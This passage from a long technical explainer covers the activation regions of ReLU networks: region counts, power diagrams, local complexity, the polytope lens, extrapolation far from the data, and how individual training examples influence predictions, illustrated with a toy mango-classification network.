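| *h*₂ | 2·softness − 1 | W (0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | colour + 2·softness − 1.5 | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.15 |
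| *h*₁, *h*₃ | 0.7 − softness | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| *h*₂, *h*₃ | softness − colour + 0.2 | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.7 |
| all three | softness − 0.3 | Q (0.9, 0.8) | 0.5 |

Three units could form eight patterns, but *h*₃ can never be on alone, because colour and softness cannot add up to more than 1.2 if both are below 0.5.

No other choice of weights would give more than seven regions. The first line cuts the plane in two. The second crosses the first at most once, so it has at most two pieces, and each piece splits one region, which makes four. The third line has at most three pieces, which makes seven. With *n* units and *d* inputs, the same reasoning gives at most

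C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* units out of *n*.

A second-layer unit can cut many of these regions at once. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example with two inputs and three first-layer units, which again make seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer unit bends at every line it meets and closes into a ring. It crosses six of the regions and splits each in two, which raises the total to thirteen.

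### How many regions a network has

Depth can multiply the number of regions. Two ReLU units can compute |*x*|, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Four first-layer units can therefore replace the inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) with (|*x*₁|, |*x*₂|), which folds the four quarters of the plane on top of one another. Any cut that the second layer makes in the folded quarter then appears in all four quarters of the original plane.

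Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, generalised this idea into a lower bound on the largest number of regions an architecture can have. For *d* inputs and *L* hidden layers with *n*₁, …, *n*_*L* units (at least *d* in each), the maximum is at least

⌊*n*₁/*d*⌋^*d* · … · ⌊*n*_(*L*−1)/*d*⌋^*d* · [C(*n*_*L*, 0) + … + C(*n*_*L*, *d*)],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Two layers of four units on two inputs can reach at least 2² × (1 + 4 + 6) = 44 regions. One layer of eight units can reach at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37.

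The gap is small here, but each additional layer multiplies it. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) increases each factor from ⌊*n*/*d*⌋^*d* to (⌊*n*/*d*⌋ + 1)^*d* for networks with at least 3*d* units in every layer.

These formulas describe how many regions an architecture could have with ideal weights. With all its weights at zero, the same architecture has a single region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked where real networks fall between these extremes. As one illustration, they added a little random noise to the weights of a known construction in which 3*n* + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2^*n* teeth, and most of the teeth disappeared.

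They proved that, with ordinary random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units. Along the segment, the input to a typical unit changes at a moderate rate and crosses the unit's threshold only a few times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of regions instead of multiplying the number already there. For three hidden layers of 64 units, this gives about 200 regions along a line, whereas the improved lower bound shows that at least 274,625 are possible.

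The theorem covers untrained networks, but trained ones behaved similarly. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of units, dipped slightly early in training, and then recovered.

Gaines and Bi later counted every region of some small trained networks, so their counts cover the whole input space and not only lines through it. The networks had four inputs and learned to separate three clusters of points. The table compares the average counts for networks with layers of 16 units with two values from the formulas above.

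| Hidden layers of 16 units | Regions counted after training | Most that one layer with as many units could have | Lower bound on this architecture's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 983 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 614 billion |

The trained deep networks had about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units, so depth hardly multiplied the number of regions. This is only one small synthetic task, but the result fits what Hanin and Rolnick found when they counted regions along lines through the input space.

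The number of regions is therefore unlikely to explain generalisation. The MNIST networks had roughly as many regions at the start, when their weights were random, as they had after training, when their test accuracy was 95% to 98%.

### A nearest-centre rule with offsets

Activation regions have an exact mathematical link to nearest neighbours. It comes from 2018 work by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, who described networks using splines, which are functions made by joining simple pieces. A max-affine spline is a function that takes the largest of several linear functions. A ReLU unit is one because it outputs the larger of two linear functions, *w*·*x* + *b* and 0, so a ReLU layer is a collection of max-affine splines, one per unit. *SplineCam* (2023) notes that convolution and max-pooling layers, both common in image networks, also have this form.

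*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) builds on this description to study the regions of a layer as a power diagram. A power diagram divides a space by a nearest-centre rule in which each centre also has an offset. The derivation for ReLU takes only a few lines. Let *a*ᵢ be 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off. A unit is on exactly when *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ is positive, so the pattern that occurs at *x* is the one that makes

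Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ) = *c*·*x* + *B*

as large as possible, where *c* = Σ*a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ and *B* = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. Since ‖*x* − *c*‖² = ‖*x*‖² − 2*c*·*x* + ‖*c*‖², this is the same as making

‖*x* − *c*‖² − (‖*c*‖² + 2*B*)

as small as possible. Each pattern thus has a centre *c*, the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, and an offset ‖*c*‖² + 2*B*. If all the offsets were equal, every input would belong to its nearest centre, just as in the nearest-neighbour rule.

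In the mango network, the pattern with *h*₁ and *h*₂ on has its centre at (1, 1) and an offset of 0. The pattern with only *h*₃ on has the same centre but an offset of −0.4, so its score is always 0.4 higher and the pattern never occurs. Mango Q, at (0.9, 0.8), has a squared distance of 0.05 from (1, 1) and 2.65 from (2, 2), the centre for all three units. But subtracting the second centre's offset of 3.6 gives a score of −0.95, the lowest of all, so Q belongs to the region where all three units are on.

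No mango can be at (2, 2), since colour and softness cannot exceed 1. The centres are not training examples. Three of them coincide with mangoes U, V and W only because of the numbers in this example. If we double the weight and threshold of *h*₁ and halve its contribution to the output, the network computes the same function with the same regions, but the centre at V moves to (2, 0).

The rule also selects a linear function rather than a label, so two inputs that share a nearest centre can get different labels if the function crosses the decision threshold between them. Later layers apply a nearest-centre rule to the features they receive, which *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) describes as repeatedly subdividing the earlier regions of the input space. All of this holds for any weights, so the power diagram alone gives no reason to expect correct predictions on new examples.

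### What training does to the regions

If the number of regions stays much the same, training might still move their boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick measured how far 10,000 random points were from the nearest boundary. For an input *x* this distance is the smallest value of

|*z*(*x*) − *b*|/‖∇*z*(*x*)‖

over all units, where *z* is the weighted sum that enters a unit, *b* here is the level at which the unit switches on, and ∇*z* shows how quickly *z* changes with the input. In the mango network, P at (0.4, 0.3) is 0.1 away from the nearest boundary, the line where colour is 0.5.

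For MNIST networks with *N* units, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/*N* and 1.5/*N* throughout training, and points taken from the training or test images gave similar results. Within that range, the distance rose quickly and then fell slowly. When plotted against test accuracy, the change looked like two phases, in which regions grow and then shrink. Hanin and Rolnick suggested, as speculation, that a network might first learn general patterns, which would let regions grow, and later memorise individual examples, which would require smaller regions. In one network they also saw a slight shift towards larger regions after training, which they note agrees with results that Novak and colleagues published in 2018.

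Much longer training can lead to grokking, a sudden late improvement in generalisation or robustness after a network fits its training data. Neel Nanda's *Interlude* describes networks that learn addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums. They first memorise the examples and, if training continues, abruptly start to generalise. Patel and Montúfar's *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that experiments by Humayun and colleagues in 2024 linked grokking to a movement of the regions. Late in training, the number of regions near the training data fell sharply while the networks became more robust to adversarial examples. The functions became nearly flat around the data, and the region boundaries gathered near the borders between classes.

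This need not conflict with Hanin and Rolnick's results, since they followed their networks for only 20 passes through the training set.

Patel and Montúfar looked for a theory behind the late drop. They defined a network's local complexity as the average density of region boundaries around the data. To prevent the result from depending on the exact position of each boundary, they added a little random noise to every unit's threshold and took the average. The local complexity is then approximately

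Σ E[‖∇*z*ᵢ(*x*)‖ · ρᵢ(*z*ᵢ(*x*))],

summed over the units that can affect the output at *x*. The factor ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy threshold at the unit's current input. It is large when the unit is close to switching.

With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the mango network has a boundary density of about 3.0 at P, 0.05 at Q and practically 0 at U, because P has two boundaries nearby and U is far from all of them. Averaging the density over the distribution of mangoes would give the local complexity.

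Patel and Montúfar proved three kinds of result about this quantity:

- If the gradients are bounded, a network whose layers respond to only a few independent directions of the input has low local complexity. This fits the earlier evidence that training can make a network ignore irrelevant differences.
- Local complexity limits how steep the network's output is on average around the data, up to some correction terms. The limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can magnify a difference.
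- Small weights keep local complexity low, which suggests one way in which weight decay could thin out the boundaries near the data.

The second result connects boundaries with robustness. In a network with one input, if the output at a correctly classified point is above γ, it must fall by more than γ before the label changes. It cannot fall that far within the surrounding interval if the average slope is small enough, given how densely the data cover that interval.

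Patel and Montúfar trained a network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the standard size. Late in training, its local complexity and average slope both dropped while its robustness rose. The relationship was less regular in other settings. This irregularity is consistent with the bound, because the later layers can start to magnify differences more while the boundaries become sparser.

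Robustness does not guarantee generalisation, though, because a classifier can be robust around every training image and still mislabel a new image far from all of them. Patel and Montúfar expect networks with simple regions to generalise well, but they leave a bound on the gap between training and test error to future work.

Gaines and Bi proved that a region has at most 2*d* neighbours on average, where *d* is the number of inputs and regions are neighbours if they share a face. With two inputs, for example, the average is at most four. The bound holds for almost all weights and for any width or depth.

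They then located 10,000 training points among the regions of three trained networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and California house prices. For the two image datasets, they used regions in a hidden layer with only five or ten dimensions, because a full count would be impossible. In all three networks, regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2*d* neighbours, the upper limit on the average across all regions. Region size could explain part of this, because regions with many faces are often also large, and large regions contain more points whatever the network has learned.

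Regions with training data also differed from other regions in a way that is harder to attribute to size alone. In the two classification tasks, they were more often unbounded than regions in general, while in the house-price task they were less often unbounded. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier concentrates its boundaries between the classes, which leaves the examples in the outer regions. A network that predicts prices has to follow the data everywhere. The suggested arrangement in classifiers matches what Humayun and colleagues saw late in training. Gaines and Bi did not test whether networks with this arrangement generalise better, and they write that the cause of the pattern needs further study.

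They also suggest measuring how far a test point is from the training data by counting the faces one has to cross to get from one region to the other. An earlier error bound by Ji and colleagues uses the number of units whose on/off state differs. That number can be too small, because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. In the networks with four inputs and four layers of 16 units, the two most distant regions were about 76 crossings apart, far below the theoretical limit of (16 + 1)⁴ = 83,521. A nearest-neighbour rule could use the number of crossings as a distance that comes from the network itself, but researchers would still need to test whether it predicts errors better than ordinary distance between features.

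### The polytope lens

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network has learned, have also used activation regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic elements for describing a network, because single units often respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

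Many researchers interpret networks using directions, meaning weighted combinations of units. If a direction stands for a concept, making the activations larger should only make the concept stronger. But when Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network changed its answer to "cheetah". The scaling had switched some later units on or off, so the activations were now in a different polytope.

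They also gave a reason why nearby polytopes should have similar meanings. Two polytopes that share a face differ only in whether a single unit is on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing the face adds or removes only that unit's contribution, which is zero at the face and grows with distance from it. Unless the unit has unusually large weights, the network therefore treats inputs on the two sides similarly. This is the closest the proposal comes to explaining generalisation, since the network would treat a new example much like training examples in the surrounding polytopes.

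Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and on small language models in the GPT-2 family.

They first predicted that small groups of polytopes would each have one meaning, even where a direction has several. They recorded each polytope as a list of ones and zeros showing which units were on and off, and used a standard algorithm to group similar lists. Many groups had a clear meaning, such as terms for patients in medical trials. Grouping the raw activations worked as well, and produced clusters for particular animals, DNA sequences and emotional states. But the directions they found with a standard method also mostly had one meaning each, across many polytopes, which weakens the case for polytopes as the better unit of description.

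The second prediction was that more boundaries would lie between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the units whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two sets of activations. This corrects for the fact that distant points are separated by more boundaries in any case. In the trained InceptionV1, the density of boundaries was lower within classes than between them, but in an untrained network it was not. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output, where the features are more closely related to the class.

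Finally, they predicted that the network's answer would change where scaled activations cross a dense band of boundaries. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, and untrained networks had no such peak. But when they scaled the activations up, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries.

Black and colleagues also posted their work on the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter, almost certainly Nanda, raised two objections. The commenter refers to "my modular addition work", and Nanda and Lieberum had published such work the month before in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022).

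The first objection was about language models such as GPT-2, which rescale their activations to a standard length before each layer. Rescaling preserves the activations' direction but can move them into another polytope, so the objector expected training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Sharkey replied that this seemed reasonable but that a network can have both. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is in effect a set of directions. In his view, polytopes matter only for what a perfectly linear account cannot explain, and the layers themselves are still nonlinear.

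The commenter answered that the account based on directions is not perfectly linear either, because nonlinear layers can turn one set of meaningful directions into another. The second objection was that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so this mathematical fact cannot support the proposal. Polytopes would have to make it easier to understand what a particular network is doing.

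Sharkey's reply came before this objection and does not answer it. The paper's second experiment partly answers it, because the difference in boundary density appeared in the trained network but not in the untrained one. The arrangement of boundaries is therefore a better candidate for predicting generalisation than their number, which is about the same before and after training.

But an untrained network neither fits its training labels nor generalises, so it is an easy comparison. A network that has memorised random labels would be a stricter one. It too must separate training images with different labels, and it may well place extra boundaries between them. If it does, a high density of boundaries between classes in the training data would be a sign that a network has fitted its labels, whether or not it can label new images correctly.

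## What guides the network in polytopes that contain no training examples?

Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* that test inputs to deep networks overwhelmingly fall in activation regions that contain no training examples.

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) measured how often examples share a region. If *n* examples occupy *m* regions, their redundancy ratio is (*n* − *m*)/*n*. For image networks of ordinary size trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, the ratio was close to zero on both training and test images. The fraction of examples that share a region is at most twice this ratio, so a new image from the same source will seldom fall in the same region as a training image. Very narrow networks were an exception. In the narrowest ones with a single hidden layer, nearly all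 MNIST images shared regions. An untrained network also gave almost every MNIST image its own region, so this separation does not come from learning.

Fitting the examples inside each region therefore can't explain the predictions. For CIFAR-10 images, a region's linear function has 3,072 slopes and a constant for each class. One training example would give only one equation per class for these 3,073 numbers, and most regions contain no training examples.

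### How regions share weights

The functions in different regions are not independent, because they all come from the same weights. In a network with two hidden layers, the slopes in a region form the matrix

*J* = W₃A₂W₂A₁W₁,

where the W's are the weight matrices and the A's record which units are on. Crossing the boundary of unit *i* in the first layer changes one entry of A₁, so *J* changes by

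± (column *i* of W₃A₂W₂) × (row *i* of W₁).

This is a rank-one matrix, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. For CIFAR-10, *J* has 30,720 entries, but a column of 10 numbers and a row of 3,072 determine the whole change.

Any continuous function made of linear pieces changes by a rank-one matrix at a flat border, since the two pieces must agree all along it. A network adds a further restriction, because the same weights determine the change at many borders. In the mango network with output *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ − *h*₃, switching on *h*₂ always adds 2·softness − 1:

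| Units already on | Function before *h*₂ switches on | Function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 2·softness − 1 |
| *h*₁ | colour − 0.5 | colour + 2·softness − 1.5 |
| *h*₁, *h*₃ | 0.7 − softness | softness − 0.3 |

Suppose the only training examples are U, V and W, which lie respectively in the regions where no unit is on, only *h*₁ is on, and only *h*₂ is on. A mango at (0.55, 0.55) switches on both *h*₁ and *h*₂, so its region contains no training examples. The function there is the sum of the functions in V's and W's regions minus the one in U's region, so the functions in the three occupied regions determine the function in this one. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) proves general results of this kind under the name "continuity restriction".

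The same network shows how this guidance can fail. Unit *h*₃ is off for all three training mangoes, so its output weight, which is −1, could take any value without affecting the fit. But changing that weight to −4 would change the network's output at mango Q from 0.5 to −1. Gradient descent wouldn't correct a bad value, because small changes to the weights of *h*₃ don't affect the training error. The weights stay where they started unless a penalty shrinks them.

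In deeper networks, the effect of a unit also depends on which later units are on. Hanin and Rolnick write the slope of the output with respect to one input as a sum over open paths, which run from that input to the output through units that are on. Each path contributes the product of its weights, and crossing a unit's boundary adds or removes only the paths through that unit. If a network has three layers of 64 units and half the units in each layer are on, there are 32,768 open paths, and 1,024 of them, about 3%, pass through each active unit. In a narrower layer, a larger share of the paths passes through each active unit. This fits the finding in *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) that the largest changes in slope occur at the boundaries of units in the narrowest layer.

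Small changes from one region to the next can still add up if a test input is many regions away from the training examples. Architecture also matters. *TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu) extracted the linear functions that trained networks apply to data and found that convolutional and fully connected networks use their regions for generalisation in significantly different ways. A network that has memorised random labels also shares weights between its regions just as much as one that generalises. Weight sharing therefore explains how training examples can influence a region that contains none of them, but not why that influence should lead to correct predictions.

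### Counting training examples in similar regions

If regions with similar on/off patterns have similar functions, a network should be more reliable on inputs whose patterns are close to those of many training examples. Ji and colleagues derived an error bound from this idea.

They began with a standard bound for a single region. If it contains *N*ᵢ training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error is at most the training error there plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2*N*ᵢ)). At 95% confidence, the added term is 1.36 with one example, already more than the largest possible error, and it is infinite with none. They therefore used evidence from other regions as well:

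1. Record which units are on and off for each training example and for the new input.
2. Score the similarity of two patterns as exp(−*H*²/(2ρ²)), where *H* is the number of units whose state differs. With ρ = 16, patterns that differ in 16 units have a similarity of 0.61, and patterns that differ in 48 units have a similarity of 0.01.
3. Add up the similarities of all training examples to the new input's pattern. Divide by the total of such sums over all patterns, so that the results add up to 1. This gives the pattern's density, *P*.
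4. Compute a smoothed training error, which gives more weight to mistakes on examples with similar patterns.

In the mango network with ρ = 1, the density is 0.25 in U's region, 0.15 in the empty region around (0.55, 0.55) and 0.03 in Q's region. This ordering makes sense because Q is the mango whose output depends on the unconstrained unit.

With *N* training examples, the expected smoothed error is at most

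smoothed training error + (1/*P*)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2*N*)).

For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0061, so the second term is about 0.6 at a density of 0.01 and about 6 at a density of 0.001. A bound of 6 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Since the densities add up to 1, at most 100 patterns can have a density of 0.01 or more. Even a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and with ρ = 16 none of them can have a density above 10⁻²⁸. Ji and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of the bound and use it only to rank inputs.

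There are other reasons not to treat the bound as a guarantee. It limits the smoothed error, which can differ from the error in the region itself. The proof also treats the network as fixed before the examples are drawn, although the network was trained on them. If a network reproduces every training label, its smoothed training error is zero everywhere and only the density matters, so a network that has memorised random labels could receive the same bound as one that generalises. The theorem also holds for any non-negative similarity score, so the case for this particular score has to come from experiments.

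Ji and colleagues tested the score on two standard image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. They chose ρ and δ so that the score best separated right from wrong answers on validation images, then discarded the test images with the worst scores. For comparison, they also discarded images using entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its class probabilities. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over many cut-offs.

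| Dataset and network | All test images | Filtered by the density bound | Filtered by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 72.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% |

Discarding images that the density bound rated as doubtful raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, but entropy did slightly better in three of the four cases and needs no training examples once the network is trained. The bound did have an advantage on images from other datasets. Photographs of house numbers should be unfamiliar to a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, and the bound rated a random house number as more doubtful than a random CIFAR-10 test image 91.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for entropy. CIFAR-100 images of mammals and vehicles, which resemble the CIFAR-10 classes, also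 tended to get better scores from the bound than other CIFAR-100 images did.

To keep the computation manageable, these experiments used only the patterns of the last ReLU layer. The resulting regions are much larger than the activation regions of the whole network, and the network is not linear inside them. The score is therefore close to a measure of distance in the last layer's features. Such patterns do contain most of the information about the class. He et al. got 98.6% to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST from a nearest-neighbour vote on the patterns of whole networks, and in small CIFAR-10 networks the last layer's patterns worked about as well as those of all layers combined. But low density can predict errors without causing them, as with Bonnasse-Gahot's distances.

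### Far from the data

Some empty regions stretch to infinity. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If no two classes have identical slopes in that region, one score outgrows all the others for almost every starting input, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

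Suppose that the mango network's output is the score for "good" and that "bad" always scores 0. At Q, the output is 0.5, so the confidence in "good" is 62%. Multiplying Q's colour and softness by ten gives an output of 7.7 and a confidence of 99.95%, although no such mango can exist. Pixel values also have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. A network built from a sum of Gaussians around the training examples instead loses confidence far from all of them, because every Gaussian approaches zero and the classes become equally likely.

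Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images. This greatly reduced confidence far from the data, while test error stayed similar. The training labels evidently did little to constrain the network's behaviour in those regions.

The straight-line pattern can begin much closer to the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained fully connected ReLU networks to compute various functions and then followed their outputs along lines leading away from the origin. Across many depths, widths and training settings, a straight line fitted the outputs just outside the training range with an *R*² above 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope at distance *t* differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by *t*. Roughly, a unit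 can switch on or off far out along a line only if its weights are nearly perpendicular to that line, and the share of such units falls as 1/*t*.

These networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that the infinitely wide network, given enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training inputs can lie in every direction from the origin. The mango data don't meet this condition, because colour and softness are never negative. Photographs in which camels appear only in deserts wouldn't meet it either. Xu and colleagues use that example to explain why misleading correlations can harm extrapolation.

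With unfamiliar images of ordinary brightness, networks often do something else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. They saw this on eight datasets of images and text, with several architectures and loss functions. (On one of them, a set of product reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar examples that the network got wrong. Networks tend to be less confident about these anyway, so it is weaker evidence.)

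Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. The weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training images lie largely along them. Features of unfamiliar images have smaller components in these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constants added in each layer dominate the output. When they removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the remaining constants produced almost exactly the best constant answer.

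The drift towards a constant prediction can be useful if the constant is a cautious answer. In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, which favours abstaining. The network did abstain more often as the images became noisier.

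There are exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger features than ordinary digits and moved the output away from the constant. As Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of people, a network that estimated their ages gave higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can produce a strong response if it contains something the network has learned to detect.

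Rising confidence and drift towards a constant can occur in the same network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a thousand multiplies every score by a thousand. An unfamiliar image may produce small scores at normal brightness, but those scores grow without limit as its pixel values are scaled up. Real test images stay within the normal range, so the drift is more relevant to them.

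### Units that respond to very few examples

The unconstrained unit *h*₃ is an extreme case of a problem that Liang and colleagues call neural shattering, in which units have large weights but switch on for very few training examples. It arises in the flat solutions to which gradient descent with large steps can settle. In a network with one hidden layer, flatness limits the total of

(size of the unit's incoming weights) × (size of its outgoing weight) × *g*

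over all units. For a unit that is off for most examples, *g* is the square of the share of examples that switch it on, times the average amount by which they exceed its threshold, times a factor that varies little. A unit that is on for 1% of the examples can therefore have a product of weights at least 2,500 times as large, at the same cost, as a unit that is on for half of them and exceeds its threshold by as much. A unit that is off for every example costs nothing.

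In the simulation with large training steps, the target was a linear function of ten inputs, so the ideal network would need only one linear function across all the data. Yet each of the 2,048 units was on for at most a tenth of the 512 training examples.

Narrowly active units can be harmless. In Park and colleagues' network, tiny patches fitted label noise without spoiling the predictions because they covered a vanishing share of the input space. Such units do more damage when more new inputs activate them.

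*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the shape of the data. It calls data shatterable if flat boundaries can easily cut them into many small groups. Points on a sphere are the worst case, because a flat boundary can separate any one of them from all the others. A network can then memorise every label and still satisfy the flatness condition. If the data fill a few *m*-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the upper bound on the gap between training and test error falls roughly as *n*^(−1/(2*m*+4)) with *n* training examples, whatever the dimension of the larger space. But even with *m* = 4, halving this bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

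The proof uses a point's depth, which is the smallest share of the data that any flat boundary through that point leaves on one side. If a point has depth 0.1, any unit that switches on or off there is on for at least 10% of the data and off for at least 10%, so flatness limits that unit's weights. Near the edge of the data, the depth approaches zero and the limit disappears.

In raw pixels, practically every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training examples and so has a depth of zero among them. For each such image, a first-layer unit could switch on for it and for none of the 50,000 training images, and the unit's weights could change the network's answer for that image without changing the training error. Since ordinary networks classify most of these images correctly, such units must rarely determine the answer, but the flatness condition does not explain why.

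## Does a prediction depend on the training examples nearest to it?

Networks make fewer errors on inputs close to their training data, but this correlation doesn't show that the nearby examples cause the correct predictions. A direct test is to remove training examples, retrain the network and compare its predictions.

### Removing examples and retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example *i* on test example *j* as

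P(correct on *j* after training on all examples) − P(correct on *j* after training on all examples except *i*).

These are probabilities because two training runs on the same data start from different random weights and may classify *j* differently. A training example's influence on itself is called its memorisation value. This is near 0 for a typical image, which the network would classify correctly without training on it, and near 1 for an image that the network classifies correctly only after training on its label.

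Measuring influence directly for 50,000 training images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead used random subsets:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this 4,000 times for MNIST and CIFAR-100, or 2,000 times for ImageNet.
3. For each pair of a training example *i* and a test example *j*, compare how often the networks trained with *i* and those trained without it classify *j* correctly.

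Each CIFAR-100 training image is in about 2,800 of the 4,000 subsets. If the networks trained on those subsets classify a test image correctly 90% of the time and the other 1,200 networks do so 60% of the time, the training image's influence on that test image is 0.3. The 4,000 networks provide estimates for all 500 million pairs of training and test images, with a typical error of at most 0.035. The estimates are for training sets 70% of the full size, in which one example may matter slightly more.

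Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs from the same class in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training image's memorisation value was at least 0.25.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

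When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. The images in those pairs still looked very similar, but most did not come from the same series.

To check the estimates, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000) and retrained the network 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 influenced test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So these training images helped with the test images they resembled and hardly at all with others. But the network still classified 45% of the influenced images correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing among 100 classes.

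### Rare examples and common ones

These results support Feldman's 2019 theory that networks memorise because many images belong to rare kinds. Suppose one photograph in 50,000 shows a certain rare kind of bee. A training set of 50,000 photographs then has a 37% chance of containing exactly one example. Memorising that example helps the network classify other bees of that kind, but the training method cannot distinguish it from a mislabelled image, so it has to memorise both to reach the highest accuracy.

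This gives a reason to fit every label, which the theorems about exact-fit rules do not. Feldman and Zhang point out that methods that don't fit every label can also reach the best possible error under the conditions of those theorems. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

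The neighbour account therefore passes the causal test for atypical images, whose predictions often depend on one similar training image. But about 91% of CIFAR-100 test images and 97% of ImageNet test images were in no high-influence pair. Feldman and Zhang also selected pairs by influence before checking how similar the images were, and did not test the effect of removing each test image's nearest neighbour.

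The neighbour account could still be right for ordinary images, even though no single training example has much influence on the prediction. In the trained network that Cohen and colleagues studied, a vote among 30 neighbours was as accurate as copying the nearest one's label, so removing one neighbour would rarely change the result.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* how similar examples can hide one another's influence. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. One thousand records were unique. The other 500 consisted of 100 questions, each paired with five answers that differed in a single token (a word or part of a word). Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, but including a record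 with near-duplicates lowered the loss on it by only 0.50. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely than the unique ones. The model depended on the group of near-duplicates, although no single record in it seemed very important.

The same happens with photographs. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 images and found one image whose near-duplicate had as much influence on it as the image itself (0.668 in both cases). A prediction about an ordinary cat may likewise depend on hundreds of similar training images of cats, and testing this would require removing many of them together.

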